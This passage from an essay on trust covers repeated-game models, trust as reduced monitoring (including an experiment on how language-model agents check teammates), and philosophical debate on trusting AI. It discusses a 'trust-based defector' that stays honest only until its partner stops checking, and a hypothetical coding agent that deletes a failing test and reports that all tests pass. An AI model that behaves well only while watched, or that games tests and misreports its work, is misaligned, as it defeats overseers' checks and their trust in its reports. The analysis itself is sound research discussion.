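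The second player learns nothing about which type of player she faces during those 918 rounds, because a selfish player and a tit-for-tat player behave identically. She started with a 10% estimate that her partner was the tit-for-tat player, and her estimate should still be 10%. She has benefited from his cooperation, but it is evidence of what he stands to lose by defecting rather than of his character.

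The doubt can be indirect. Even if she knows that he is selfish, they can cooperate as long as he isn't sure that she knows. He tries to fool her, and she pretends to be fooled because she also does better that way. The outcome also depends on what the players suspect about each other. If each suspects that the other may enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake, rather than being committed to tit-for-tat, cooperation is possible but not certain. If only one of them suspects this, both defect throughout.

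Uncertainty about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. The grocer would therefore do better to keep her retirement date vague.

These models fit people's behaviour reasonably well. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model in an experiment and concluded that it appears to predict behaviour well. In *The Trust-Building Game*, Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman (2025) review an experiment in which people sent and returned more as a repeated trust game went on. They also report that trust often drops suddenly towards the end of fixed-length games.

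### Too many possible outcomes

A high enough discount factor makes honest dealing possible, but many other outcomes are possible as well. The folk theorem describes the range of these outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who care somewhat less about the future than the present. In a two-player game that goes on indefinitely, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more on average than the other could hold them down to. They sustain an outcome when neither could gain by departing from the arrangement at any point, including when it is time to carry out a punishment.

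In the trust game, the grocer can guarantee herself 0 and hold the wholesaler to 0 by not buying. Honest dealing gives both of them more, so the theorem covers it. Now suppose he cheats on every third delivery and she puts up with it. If she gets 1 from an honest delivery and −1 from a short one, her average is 1/3. With R = 1 and T = 3, his is 5/3. Both averages are above 0, so if they are patient enough, they could continue this way forever, with each punishing any departure. They could also never trade. She doesn't buy because she expects him to cheat, and he would cheat because he expects no further orders.

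The folk theorem shows which outcomes are possible, and it doesn't make honest ones more likely than others. It also doesn't apply if players are too impatient. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which permanent defection is the only stable outcome if the discount factor δ is below 1/2, but many others are stable when δ equals 1/2. They also cite work showing that patience may not be enough if players can't observe each other's moves directly and chance affects the results.

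Uncertainty about the other player's type still leaves too many possible outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long game of fixed length, a tiny probability that a player is irrational can support any of these outcomes, depending on the form the irrationality takes. Kreps and colleagues got cooperation because they assumed that the irrational player might be playing tit-for-tat, and a different assumption could have produced a different result.

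Expectations therefore matter. *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) tested this with markets of seven employers and ten workers over 15 periods. Employers offered wages, and workers then chose how much effort to make. Before the start, some employers saw real examples of hard-working employees from earlier sessions, while others saw examples of shirkers. When employers could break their wage promises and couldn't track individual workers, this initial difference in trust had no effect on the gains from trade. When promises were binding but employers still couldn't track workers, it had an effect that faded over time. The effect was large and mostly lasting only when promises were binding and employers could also see how each worker had performed before. In that case, trusting employers offered high wages, found out who responded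 well, and kept rewarding those workers, while distrustful employers paid low wages from the start and so never found out which workers would respond well to higher ones.

### Taking someone's interests into account

The political scientist Russell Hardin gave a philosophical version of the repeated-play view. He held that one person trusts another when she thinks it is in his interest to take her interests seriously, usually because he wants their relationship to continue. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, quotes a version of this idea from Hardin's work with Karen Cook and Margaret Levi, in which we trust you because we think you "encapsulate our interests in your own."

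On this account, the wholesaler's reasons matter as well as his conduct. If he fills the sacks only because a government inspector weighs them, the grocer can rely on getting her potatoes, but he isn't considering her interests. If he fills them because he wants to keep her as a customer, he has to pay attention to what she cares about. This matters when something unexpected happens. After a bad harvest, for example, the second wholesaler might ring her to ask whether she would rather have fewer potatoes or smaller ones, which no inspector requires.

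Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes how people reach this point. He sees trust as the opposite of coercion. To trust someone is to let them do as they wish because you believe they will take your interests into account. He thinks building trust usually takes many small interactions rather than grand gestures, and he focuses on bids and boundaries. A bid is an action that invites a response, such as hinting that your birthday is coming up, and a good response brings two people closer. Setting a boundary means clearly turning down a bid that you would resent having accepted.

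Ngo argues that trust without boundaries is fragile. If two people never refuse each other anything, the first refusal feels like a disaster. If a friend sometimes says no, her yes means more, and you can ask her for things without worrying that she secretly minds. In the trust game, the other party learns something about your payoffs when you refuse. A grocer who uses a grim trigger ignores that information. She leaves forever after one short sack, even if the wholesaler warned her that he couldn't fill the order.

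Starting with small orders limits the grocer's losses from partners who cheat early, but it doesn't show her what a partner will do when he has nothing more to gain by waiting. Suppose she increases her order by 20% each week until it reaches the size she wants, so that R and T also grow by 20%. Take a wholesaler with a δ of 0.6, which is below the minimum of 2/3 for R = 1 and T = 3. If he cheats now, he gets 3. If he waits a week and then cheats on a larger order, he gets 1 + 0.6 × 3 × 1.2 = 3.16, so he waits. Once the orders stop growing, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8, so he cheats at once. The grocer doesn't know his δ, and he delivers full sacks until the week when she has the most to lose.

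### What the truster needs to find out

Under the task definition, the main evidence for trust is a record of success on similar tasks. The repeated-play definition also requires the truster to know about the situation, starting with what the other party gains from an honest round and what it would gain from the most profitable betrayal open to it. If the truster has just increased the gain from betrayal, they can infer little about its new size from the other party's honest history.

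She also needs to know how long the other party expects to keep dealing with her. A wholesaler who has secretly decided to sell his business has a very low δ, whatever his past conduct. The danger is greatest if he knows that their dealings will end soon and she doesn't.

Memory is necessary too, but mainly on the truster's side. If a different clerk places the grocer's order each week and nobody keeps notes, the wholesaler can cheat her without consequence. The wholesaler himself needs foresight rather than memory, because he will be honest only if he expects her to remember.

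He must also expect her to notice. Suppose she detects a short delivery with probability d and never learns of those she misses. The minimum discount factor rises to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − R + dR).

With R = 1 and T = 3, the minimum δ is still 2/3 if she catches every short delivery, but it rises to 0.80 if she catches half of them and 0.95 if she catches one in ten. A truster who wants to check less over time has to keep d, the chance of catching a short delivery, high enough that the other party's δ still meets the minimum.

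Finally, she needs to know how well the wholesaler could replace her. If he can find another customer worth u a week, losing her hurts him less, and the minimum discount factor becomes (T − R)/(T − u). With u = 0.5, it is 0.80. If he can immediately find someone just as profitable who hasn't heard of his cheating, u = R and the minimum is 1, so no discount factor below 1 will keep him honest.

The grocer's own outside options work in the opposite direction. If she has nowhere else to buy potatoes, the wholesaler may doubt that she would leave. Her threat to leave then does little to restrain him, even though he would lose a lot if she left.

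### Is this only prudence?

Someone might object that a wholesaler who is honest because honesty is profitable is merely prudent, and so is a grocer who buys from him because she has calculated that it is worthwhile. Baier's customers, who kept using a shop because guards would frighten off poisoners, relied on the shop without trusting it. Similarly, Kuipers defines trust as accepting vulnerability, so if a credible threat of punishment removes the risk of exploitation, the truster has no vulnerability left to accept.

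This seems right for the rare cases where the truster knows all the payoffs and they leave only one possible outcome. But the grocer doesn't know the wholesaler's δ or whether he is about to go bankrupt. The folk theorem also shows that even full knowledge of the payoffs usually leaves open whether two parties will deal honestly, cheat each other in some regular pattern or not deal at all. So the grocer has to act on an expectation that the incentives don't settle. The employers in Bartling and colleagues' study were in the same position. Those who started with low trust did worse than those who started with high trust, even though both groups faced the same rules.

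The objection does expose an ambiguity in the repeated-play definition. If the wholesaler gains most over the long run by being honest, he is not really a party that "could gain by betrayal." The definition makes sense only if "gain" means a gain in the current round, which he might or might not think worth the later loss.

The grocer's expectations for the last delivery, when both of them know she is retiring, also help show what her trust rests on. If she expects short sacks, her trust was a judgement about his incentives, and little is lost by calling it prudence. If she expects full ones, she believes something about him that the δ condition doesn't cover. The students who gave a stranger back more than the stranger had sent show that this belief isn't always foolish. The repeated-play definition allows for both expectations, which is convenient for a theory of cooperation, but people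 who want trust to mean something about character will find it too broad.

### What do the games measure?

Another objection is that people in trust games may simply be generous or like taking risks, rather than trusting their partners. The economist James Cox tried to separate these motives in 2004 by comparing the trust game with games in which one player has no real choice. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated his experiment online with Americans outside universities. Like Cox, they found that first players sent less when the second player couldn't return anything. Part of what people send in a normal trust game is therefore a gift, while the rest seems to depend on expecting something back. But second players who had received money automatically didn't return significantly less than those whose partners had chosen to send it, so the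 study couldn't distinguish repaying trust from ordinary concern for others.

Trust also seems to differ from a taste for risk. Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman report that when the economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser compared decisions to trust a person with equivalent lotteries, people demanded a considerably higher chance of a good result before they would trust a person than before they would take the lottery. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* quotes Bohnet saying that risk-taking is "very different" when the uncertainty comes from another person rather than nature. Losing money to a cheat apparently feels worse than losing the same amount to bad luck. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) adds that first players in the Berg game lose money on average in many studies, so if people saw the game purely as an investment, they would keep making bad investments.

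The games measure something besides generosity and risk-taking, but they don't fully separate it from them. The objection is strongest against using the amount sent as a score for one person's trust. It is weaker against the theory of repeated play, which is about what each party would do given its payoffs and expectations. Researchers can test that theory by changing the payoffs and seeing how behavior changes.

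### From games to robots

Razin and Feigh tried to connect this theory with research on trust between people and robots, which had developed separately for three decades. They used interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology that measures how much a person's payoff depends on their own choice, on their partner's choice and on whether the two choices match. From these quantities they calculated an index of trust and a measure of commitment, which falls as a person's alternatives improve. They adapted the trust index from the psychologist John Gottman's research on couples, which is also the source of Ngo's idea of bids.

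They first tested these measures on games that students had played against each other for money, keeping the 106 games that met the exposure and improvement conditions. The standard prediction, which assumes that both players are selfish and reason backwards from the payoffs, accounted for about 75% of the variance in whether first players trusted and 98% of the variance in whether second players honoured that trust. The new measures improved the predictions for first players but added little for second players, who mostly chose whatever paid them more.

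Razin and Feigh then gave 60 people written scenarios with payoff tables. Some involved other people, such as asking a stranger to watch their luggage, and others involved machines, such as following a robot's guidance in a fire. The standard prediction now accounted for only 56% of the variance in trust. Models using the new measures did better, although they were noticeably less accurate on cases they hadn't already seen. The results for people and machines were very similar, which suggests that people can reason about a machine's payoffs much as they do about a person's, at least when they are given those payoffs in writing. The researchers supplied the numbers, so the study doesn't show whether real machines have any such payoffs.

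Razin and Feigh also doubt that trust requires a temptation to betray. In their main example, a driver decides whether to let an autonomous car take over. The car gains nothing by crashing, and its manufacturer would lose sales and reputation, yet most people would say that a driver who lets go of the wheel is trusting the car. They expect people to face a machine that does better by betraying them only very rarely. If they are right, the repeated-play definition will seldom apply to machines, and its defenders need to find AI systems, or companies behind them, that stand to gain by letting users down.

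## Trust as reduced checking

A driver who lets an autonomous car take over can watch the road or read a book. Most people would say she trusts the car more if she reads. On the third view, trust is this reduction in checking. This view applies even when the trusted party has nothing to gain by failing, so it covers tools that the repeated-play definition leaves out, such as the car. It also covers the wholesaler, whom the grocer trusts more if she weighs fewer of his sacks.

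An engineer may skip checking a coding agent's work on a single patch or gradually check less over hundreds of patches, so the view of trust as reduced checking applies to both one-off tasks and repeated dealings.

### Trust as saved effort

The view starts from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that people trust to cope with complexity. Nobody can work out how likely each possible outcome of a dealing is. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes trust, in his theory, as a rule of thumb that lets people skip that calculation but exposes them to some risk.

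The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo applied a similar idea to digital systems in 2010, calling it e-trust. Taddeo treats trust as a property of another relation, such as delegating to someone or buying from them, much as speed is a property of a journey, whereas most philosophers treat trust as a relation in itself between two parties and compare it with reliance. Delegation with e-trust takes less effort and supervision than delegation without it. Baier later wrote that trust "involves economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits", so someone who adds audits shows less trust.

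Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, develops this idea into a full account of trust in AI. He begins with the claim that people want their reliance on a system to be appropriate, efficient, and based on what the system can really do. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Trust, for Ferrario, is a measure of how efficient appropriate reliance is.

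His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob is as good as his colleagues at knowing when to follow the system, but he spends far more effort on it. He compares its documentation with the latest research, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has a data engineer build him an interface for inspecting the model. His colleagues get the same results with much less work, so they trust the system more than he does. A success rate alone would not show this difference, because it measures how well a doctor relies on the system but not how much effort that takes.

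Ferrario then supposes that Bob comes to understand the system better, but his hospital still requires a fixed series of checks for every patient. If trust depended only on how much Bob checks, it could never rise. Ferrario thinks it can, because Bob's confidence in the system may grow while the checks stay the same. He draws on a formal account by Michele Loi and colleagues, in which trust also increases with the gain the truster expects from relying. This seems right about Bob, but it makes the account somewhat less simple, because an observer who can count his checks can't see his confidence.

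Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, arrives at a similar view from data-centre engineering. He divides trust into an assessment of whether a party keeps its promises, which decides whether to deal with it at all, and a rate of checking once dealings begin. He models his equations on kinetic energy, so the checking rate grows with the square root of the shortfall in trustworthiness that the truster isn't willing to accept as risk. If that shortfall quadruples, the rate doubles. The square root comes from the analogy with physics rather than from observed behaviour. Burgess also points out that the burden of checking depends on who is doing it. A battery-powered vehicle has to ration its checks on other machines, while a service in a data centre has much less reason to.

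### A strategy that stops looking

Models of repeated games usually assume that each player learns what the other did without effort or expense. In practice, a buyer may need to pay an expert to tell whether goods are fake. In *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, Han, Perret and Powers (2020) therefore subtract an amount, ε, from a player's payoff for every round in which that player checks. A player using tit-for-tat loses ε every round, because they have to know the other player's last move to copy it.

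The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of R = 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, T = 2 for a lone defector and −1 for the player it betrays. Each check reduces the checking player's payoff by 0.25.

The trust-based cooperator begins by playing tit-for-tat and checking every round. It keeps a score of the cooperative moves it has seen minus the defections. When the score reaches a threshold, usually 3, it starts cooperating every round and checks each round only with probability *q* (*p* in the papers). If a check finds a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

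Han and colleagues also include a trust-based defector, which cooperates until the threshold and then defects in every round. They give it exact knowledge of the threshold, which they call the worst case for the truster. A real exploiter would have to find out when its partner had stopped checking.

Suppose *n* rounds remain after the threshold. The defector gets T in the first of them. It gets T again in the second if the first went unchecked, which has probability 1 − *q*, and so on. Once a check finds it out, both players defect and it gets nothing more. On average it earns

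T + T(1 − q) + … + T(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = T[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] / q.

An honest partner would earn *n*R, ignoring the cost of any checks it makes. With 50 rounds left, that is 50. The table applies the formula to four checking rates.

| Checking rate, q | Cost of checking an honest partner | What a betrayer earns | What the truster loses before finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 8 | 4 |
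| 10% | 1.25 | 19.9 | 9.9 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 63.6 | 31.8 |

If a truster checks one round in ten instead of every round, she saves 11.25, and honesty is still worth 50 to her partner, compared with about 20 for betrayal. Checking only one round in fifty saves her just 1 more, but raises the value of betrayal to about 64, more than honesty. Honesty and betrayal are worth the same to her partner when she checks about 3.2% of rounds, an average of 1.6 checks over the 50 rounds. With 500 rounds left, the break-even rate falls to about 0.32%, again an average of 1.6 checks. So a truster with many rounds left can check very rarely, provided her partner can't predict when.

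The checking rate needs to rise again towards the end. At 10%, a defector gains from betrayal only once 16 or fewer rounds remain, so one who knew the length of the game would do better to wait than to betray at the threshold.

The figure of 64 also assumes exactly 50 rounds. Han and colleagues describe a game that ends at random after an average of 50 rounds, but their formula treats that average as a fixed length. If the game has a 2% chance of ending after each round, betrayal is worth about 17 at a checking rate of 10% and 50.5 at a rate of 2%, so the partner is almost exactly indifferent at the lower rate. This agrees with the earlier condition on the discount factor, which requires δ to be at least 0.9804 when the grocer catches one short delivery in fifty.

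These calculations matter for a coding agent only if it would behave differently once the engineers stopped looking. In that case, their checks have to deter it as well as catch its mistakes, and dropping the last few checks would save little effort but could lead to serious harm.

### Which strategies spread

A strategy that does well against one partner may do badly in a mixed population. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who could always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat, or use either of the trust-based strategies. Players tended to copy others who earned more, and very occasionally one tried a random strategy. The researchers measured how much of the time the whole population spent on each strategy.

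When checking had no cost, tit-for-tat and trust-based cooperation were both common. As the cost rose, tit-for-tat declined sharply, and trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy up to a cost of about 0.3. At high costs, the population spent most of its time in constant defection. Adding the two trust-based strategies still increased cooperation, at least when trusters kept checking a quarter of the time.

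Trusters who checked much less than that were outcompeted by tit-for-tat, the trust-based defector or constant defection, depending on the cost of checking. When checking cost little and trusters rarely did it, the population cooperated less than it would have without any trust-based strategies. Han and colleagues found that an intermediate checking rate worked best at every cost above zero, so on this measure a population can have too much trust as well as too little.

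In games of about 20 rounds, the trust-based defector took over when all the payoffs were a thousand times larger and the cost of checking stayed the same. Defecting in a few unchecked rounds then gained more than cooperating for the remaining rounds. In longer games, trust-based cooperation survived at much higher stakes.

Perret and colleagues extended the model to two games with less conflict. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a drift, and each would like the other to shovel but would rather shovel alone than stay there. In the stag hunt, nobody gains by letting down a partner who cooperates, but cooperating alone is the worst outcome. Trust-based cooperation was common in all three games, but it raised the overall level of cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect was high. It made little difference in the stag hunt, where players who always cooperate do well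 once cooperation is established and avoid the effort of checking.

This changed when players could make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, and cooperation breaks down. A trust-based cooperator misses most accidental defections because it usually isn't checking. Perret and colleagues found that this strategy became less common as errors increased but was still frequent at an error rate of 5%. In the prisoner's dilemma, it increased cooperation the most when players erred 2% to 3% of the time, and with errors it also helped in the stag hunt. The benefit comes from missing accidental defections rather than forgiving them, since the player would have reacted had it checked.

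The best amount of checking also depended on the game. When Perret and colleagues reduced the checking rate after the threshold from 25% to 4%, cooperation rose in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt but fell in the prisoner's dilemma. They fixed the threshold and the checking rate rather than letting them evolve, and in their model a truster who catches a partner defecting never trusts that partner again. A later paper, *Formalising Trust as Reduced Monitoring in Human-AI Interaction* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2026), presents the same approach as a way to design audits of AI systems.

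### Users, developers and the price of a check

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure in a model of AI governance. Earlier models of this kind treated trust as a single decision to adopt a system. Here, users deal with a developer for ten rounds and choose how often to check whether its system is safe. They can always adopt it, never adopt it, play tit-for-tat, or check less often after three safe rounds. They can also stop trusting the developer after three unsafe rounds and check only occasionally whether it has improved.

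In the main example, the user gains 4 a round from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. A safe system costs the developer an extra 0.5 to provide, and the fine for an unsafe one is only 0.1, so the fine alone doesn't make safety worthwhile. When the cost of checking was low, developers still came to provide safe systems, because enough users were checking and would leave if a system was unsafe. At a checking cost of 0.5, the population cycled as users relaxed, developers cut corners, and users became watchful again. At a cost of 1, most users at first adopted the system without checking, developers took advantage of this, and users then stopped using it altogether.

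Bashir and colleagues conclude that governments should make checking easier, for instance through accessible audits and standard documentation, and set fines higher than the cost of safety. In their equations, a large enough fine keeps developers building safe systems even if no user ever checks. But the model fines every developer whose unsafe system people use, and leaves out how the regulator identifies those systems and what that checking costs.

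### How AI agents check each other

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures how much language models check a teammate. In each game, four agents each receive an arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers form a password. An agent can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the others' answers. In each round it can pass, submit a password, or pay one of its four coins to look at a teammate's puzzle and solve it independently. A correct password frees all the surviving agents, who keep their remaining coins. A wrong one kills the agent that submitted it, and if nobody submits, one agent dies at random.

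Three of the agents were copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that determined when its answer would be wrong. Chen tested six model versions and compared each with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games, because some models check a lot whoever they are dealing with. The table gives the average number of checks per game, and its last column covers the ten games after D's only mistake.

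| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

When D was reliable, the first four models checked roughly 60% to 85% less. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini checked somewhat less, though Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether that drop was statistically significant.

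A mistake in the first game prevented some of this trust from forming. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking about as much as if it had no memory of D's later good games. Sonnet's average was the same as if D had never failed, and Opus and GPT-5.1 fell between the two. To test trust that had already formed, Chen had D answer correctly for three games and then fail twice. Checks rose to 2.5 per game for Opus and 2.9 for Sonnet.

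The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After D's early mistake, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at D, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed 28%, up from 3%. Opus and Sonnet kept about a quarter of their checks on D and spread the rest over teammates that had made no mistakes.

Chen reports that trust recovered more slowly than it formed, and that two failures in a row did more lasting damage than two failures several games apart. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at D after consecutive failures, compared with 24% after separate ones. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. But total checking was nearly the same under both schedules, at about 2.1 checks per game for Sonnet and between 2.2 and 2.3 for Opus. A measure of trust based on total checking would therefore not have shown this difference.

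In this game, checking too much was dangerous. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash survived only 44% of the games in which D sometimes failed, and 99% of their deaths happened because nobody had submitted a password. GPT-5.1 checked the least in those games and earned the most coins in every condition. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is not a safety policy. That conclusion follows where delay is harmful, as it is by design in this game, but a game with larger penalties for wrong answers and smaller ones for delay could have ranked the models differently.

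The experiment was small, with five runs per model for the reliable D and ten for each pattern of failures. D also had nothing to gain by being wrong and couldn't react to being checked. So over many games, the agents were learning how reliable D was, as an engineer learns about a tool. The experiment didn't test whether they could handle a teammate like the trust-based defector, which behaves well until its partners stop checking.

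### Other reasons not to check

People can stop checking for reasons unrelated to trust. One engineer may merge an agent's patch unread because it is late on Friday, another because she doesn't know the programming language, and a third because he is leaving next week and no longer cares what breaks. The firm's logs would show the same unread patch in each case. Defining trust as the absence of checking doesn't match what people mean by the word, because all three engineers would count as trusting the agent completely.

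Perret and colleagues avoid the crudest version of this problem by counting a strategy as trusting only if it checks at first and then stops because the partner has behaved well. This excludes a player who always cooperates, even though it never checks. It also excludes the indifferent engineer, who would have skipped the patch whatever the agent's record. But the definition leaves out anyone who trusts from the start. The students who sent money to an anonymous stranger had no good conduct to go on, and most people would still say that many of them trusted.

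An experimenter can also distinguish trust from saving money by keeping the price of a check fixed while changing the other party's record. Chen argues on these grounds that the models weren't simply saving coins, since they would then have cut back on checks just as much when D had failed. Perret and colleagues suggest a similar experiment in which people pay to verify a chatbot's advice while the experimenter varies how often it is right. They also describe an existing trust game study in which people had to pay to see what their partner had done. People looked less when looking cost more, which is a response to price. They also looked less in later rounds, which is closer to what the theory means by trust.

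Chen's controls leave some doubt about what the models were trusting. The totals include checks on all the teammates, and GPT-5.1 without memory made only 7% of its checks on D, so most of its large drop in checking must have come from checking copies of itself less. The agents may also have learned to finish games sooner, which leaves fewer rounds to check in. An agent that submits a password early is still staking its life on answers it hasn't verified, so this can count as trust, though more in the whole team than in D.

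Laziness that depends on the record is harder to rule out. After two hundred good patches, an engineer may stop reading them because she has concluded that the agent is reliable, or because reading good patches is boring. Either could explain a gradual decline in checking after good conduct. But after a failure, an engineer who had relied on the agent's record has a reason to start reading again, while one who was merely bored may not. The rise in checking after D's mid-series failures is therefore better evidence of trust than the decline before it.

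Treating trust as reduced checking is a problem when people check less because they lack the means to check. Han and colleagues expect people to use trust-based strategies more with AI systems than with each other, because AI systems are less transparent and so take more effort to check. On this view, making a system harder to inspect can make people trust it more. That is a reasonable prediction about behaviour, but a user who has given up trying to understand a system may not feel that she trusts it at all.

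The distinction also affects how to respond to a problem. In Bashir and colleagues' model, users who found checking too burdensome adopted the system unchecked, and developers exploited them. Someone who called this excessive trust might tell users to be more suspicious, which would do little good if checking were still too burdensome. The firm with the coding agent has useful evidence in its count of unread patches, but it also needs to know how much work it takes its engineers to read a patch and whether they read more after the agent gets one wrong.

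## Whether machines can be trusted or only relied on

Suppose the coding agent can't fix a bug, so it deletes the test that exposes it and reports that all the tests pass. An engineer merges the patch unread and finds out what happened when a customer complains. Under the task definition, the agent broke its contract. Under the view of trust as reduced checking, she trusted the agent because its record had led her to stop reading its patches. Many philosophers would say she relied on the agent without trusting it, as she might rely on a shelf. In their view, you can trust only those who could betray you, and a program can't betray anyone.

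### Betrayal and disappointment

This view goes back to Baier, who wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." Her example is Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours could tell the time by them. If he had overslept one day, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed.

Baier thinks people need trust because they can't personally guard everything they care about. Someone who travels has to leave her stamp collection with somebody, who then has the power to damage it. Trusting him with it means relying on his goodwill, rather than on his selfishness or a habit he keeps up out of indifference. The firm also hands over custody of its customer database when it gives the agent the password, but it is much less clear that the agent has any goodwill to rely on.

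Holton objected that relying on someone's goodwill isn't enough for trust. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill to get her money, but he doesn't trust her. Goodwill may not be necessary either, since people trust strangers without assuming those strangers care about them. The philosopher Karen Jones tried to widen "goodwill" to include conscientiousness and similar motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she later worried that this made the term "a meaningless catchall".

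Holton's own account defines trust by the truster's attitude. To trust someone is to rely on them while taking a "participant stance", which means treating them as a person who is responsible for what they do and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail. The trickster isn't ready to feel betrayed, because he doesn't think his victim owes him anything. Holton's account seems to allow that an engineer who feels betrayed by the coding agent did trust it, perhaps foolishly. Critics reply that the account doesn't explain when the feeling is justified. An agent that deleted the test because it misread an instruction would be similar to a person who failed by accident.

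Hawley tries to fill this gap with her commitment account, on which trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. The commitment may be implicit, unwelcome or part of a role, and it doesn't have to be what motivates them. She imagines a partner who comes to rely on her to cook dinner every night. He treats her as a responsible person, but she has never committed herself to cooking, so he has no reason to feel betrayed when she doesn't cook.

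This account is the easiest of the three for a coding agent to satisfy, because it requires no particular motive. The agent may have written "I will not modify the tests" at the start of the job and then modified them. It is unclear whether the agent made a commitment or only produced the sentence. The company that sells the agent can make commitments, which the firm can read in the contract.

Hawley's account also has counterexamples. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk. The rescuers were committed to saving officers first, but the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats, so the sailor trusted the rescuers to ignore that commitment. He felt betrayed when they kept it. The Encyclopedia finds little consensus on what turns reliance into trust, which matters because the case against trusting AI depends on these accounts.

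### The case that people can only rely on AI

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, presents this case in full. His argument has roughly the following steps.

1. Trusting someone to do something involves confidence that they will do it, a belief that they are competent, and vulnerability to what they do. It also involves the possibility of betrayal, and an expectation that they will act out of goodwill or a normative commitment.
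2. An AI system can meet the conditions about confidence, competence and vulnerability.
3. It can't act out of goodwill. It would have to be moved by the fact that someone is counting on it, and it has no feelings and doesn't care what happens.
4. It can't have a normative commitment, because it isn't morally responsible for its actions and nobody can properly blame it.
5. An account of trust that leaves out betrayal and motives is really an account of reliance.
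6. People can therefore rely on an AI system but can't trust it.

Hatherley made a similar argument about medical AI in the same year. He argues that relying on someone means predicting what they will do, while trusting them means judging that they ought to do it. According to *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), he reasons that an AI system isn't aware that anyone trusts it, so it makes no sense to hold it to that standard. Hatherley calls the pursuit of trustworthy AI "a notable conceptual misunderstanding".

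The step about awareness is the weakest. Baier and Hawley both allow that people can trust someone who doesn't know they are being trusted, as a cyclist may trust a lorry driver who hasn't seen her. A defender could answer that the driver is at least capable of knowing, whereas a program isn't. But then the argument depends on what AI systems can be aware of, which has to be argued separately.

Ryan's claim about goodwill has a similar gap. He limits his paper to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and says that any emotional reaction from such a system is a programmed response. That is a poor description of a coding agent built on a language model, because nobody wrote its replies in advance. Ryan may still be right that AI systems don't care about anything, and if the agent apologises fluently for deleting the test, the apology is poor evidence that it cares.

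Ryan says it would be absurd for a carmaker to disclaim responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decisions. This is a good reason to hold the carmaker responsible, but it doesn't rule out holding the car responsible too. When surgeons make mistakes, for example, both they and their hospital have to answer for them.

In his fifth step, Ryan argues against definitions like the task definition. He follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who points out that people judge reliability by past performance but can place trust in someone with a poor record, as when they sign a peace treaty with an enemy who has broken earlier ones. But predictions can also rest on evidence other than past performance. A government might expect a ceasefire to hold because the other side has run out of ammunition. The task definition allows any evidence to count towards p, and the repeated-play definition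 is largely about incentives of this kind, so the treaty example doesn't refute either.

Ryan also discusses a story by Herman Tavani about a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani tells the robot to run a red light because his wife needs to get to hospital, and it refuses. He feels let down, but admits it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the robot's programming left it no alternative. The robot at least refused openly, while the coding agent hid what it had done. The engineer would want to know whether the agent would have deleted the test if she had been reading its patches.

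### Should people avoid trusting AI?

Durán and Pozzi distinguish the claim that trusting AI is impossible from the claim that it is undesirable. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson makes both claims. She warns that companies will try to escape liability by blaming the autonomy of their systems. Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt worry that talk of trusting medical AI will erode the deeper trust that patients place in doctors. If trusting AI is impossible, the concern is that people will talk and act as if an AI system could take on responsibilities that it can't.

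Some philosophers accept this concern but still find a use for the word "trust". Margit Sutrop says people who claim to trust an AI system really trust the people and institutions responsible for it. Philip Nickel thinks a doctor can give a system discretion over part of a decision and expect it to work as it should, while its designers are morally obliged to make sure it does. Durán and Pozzi object that this may amount to trusting the designers, who can't always foresee what a system that keeps learning will do.

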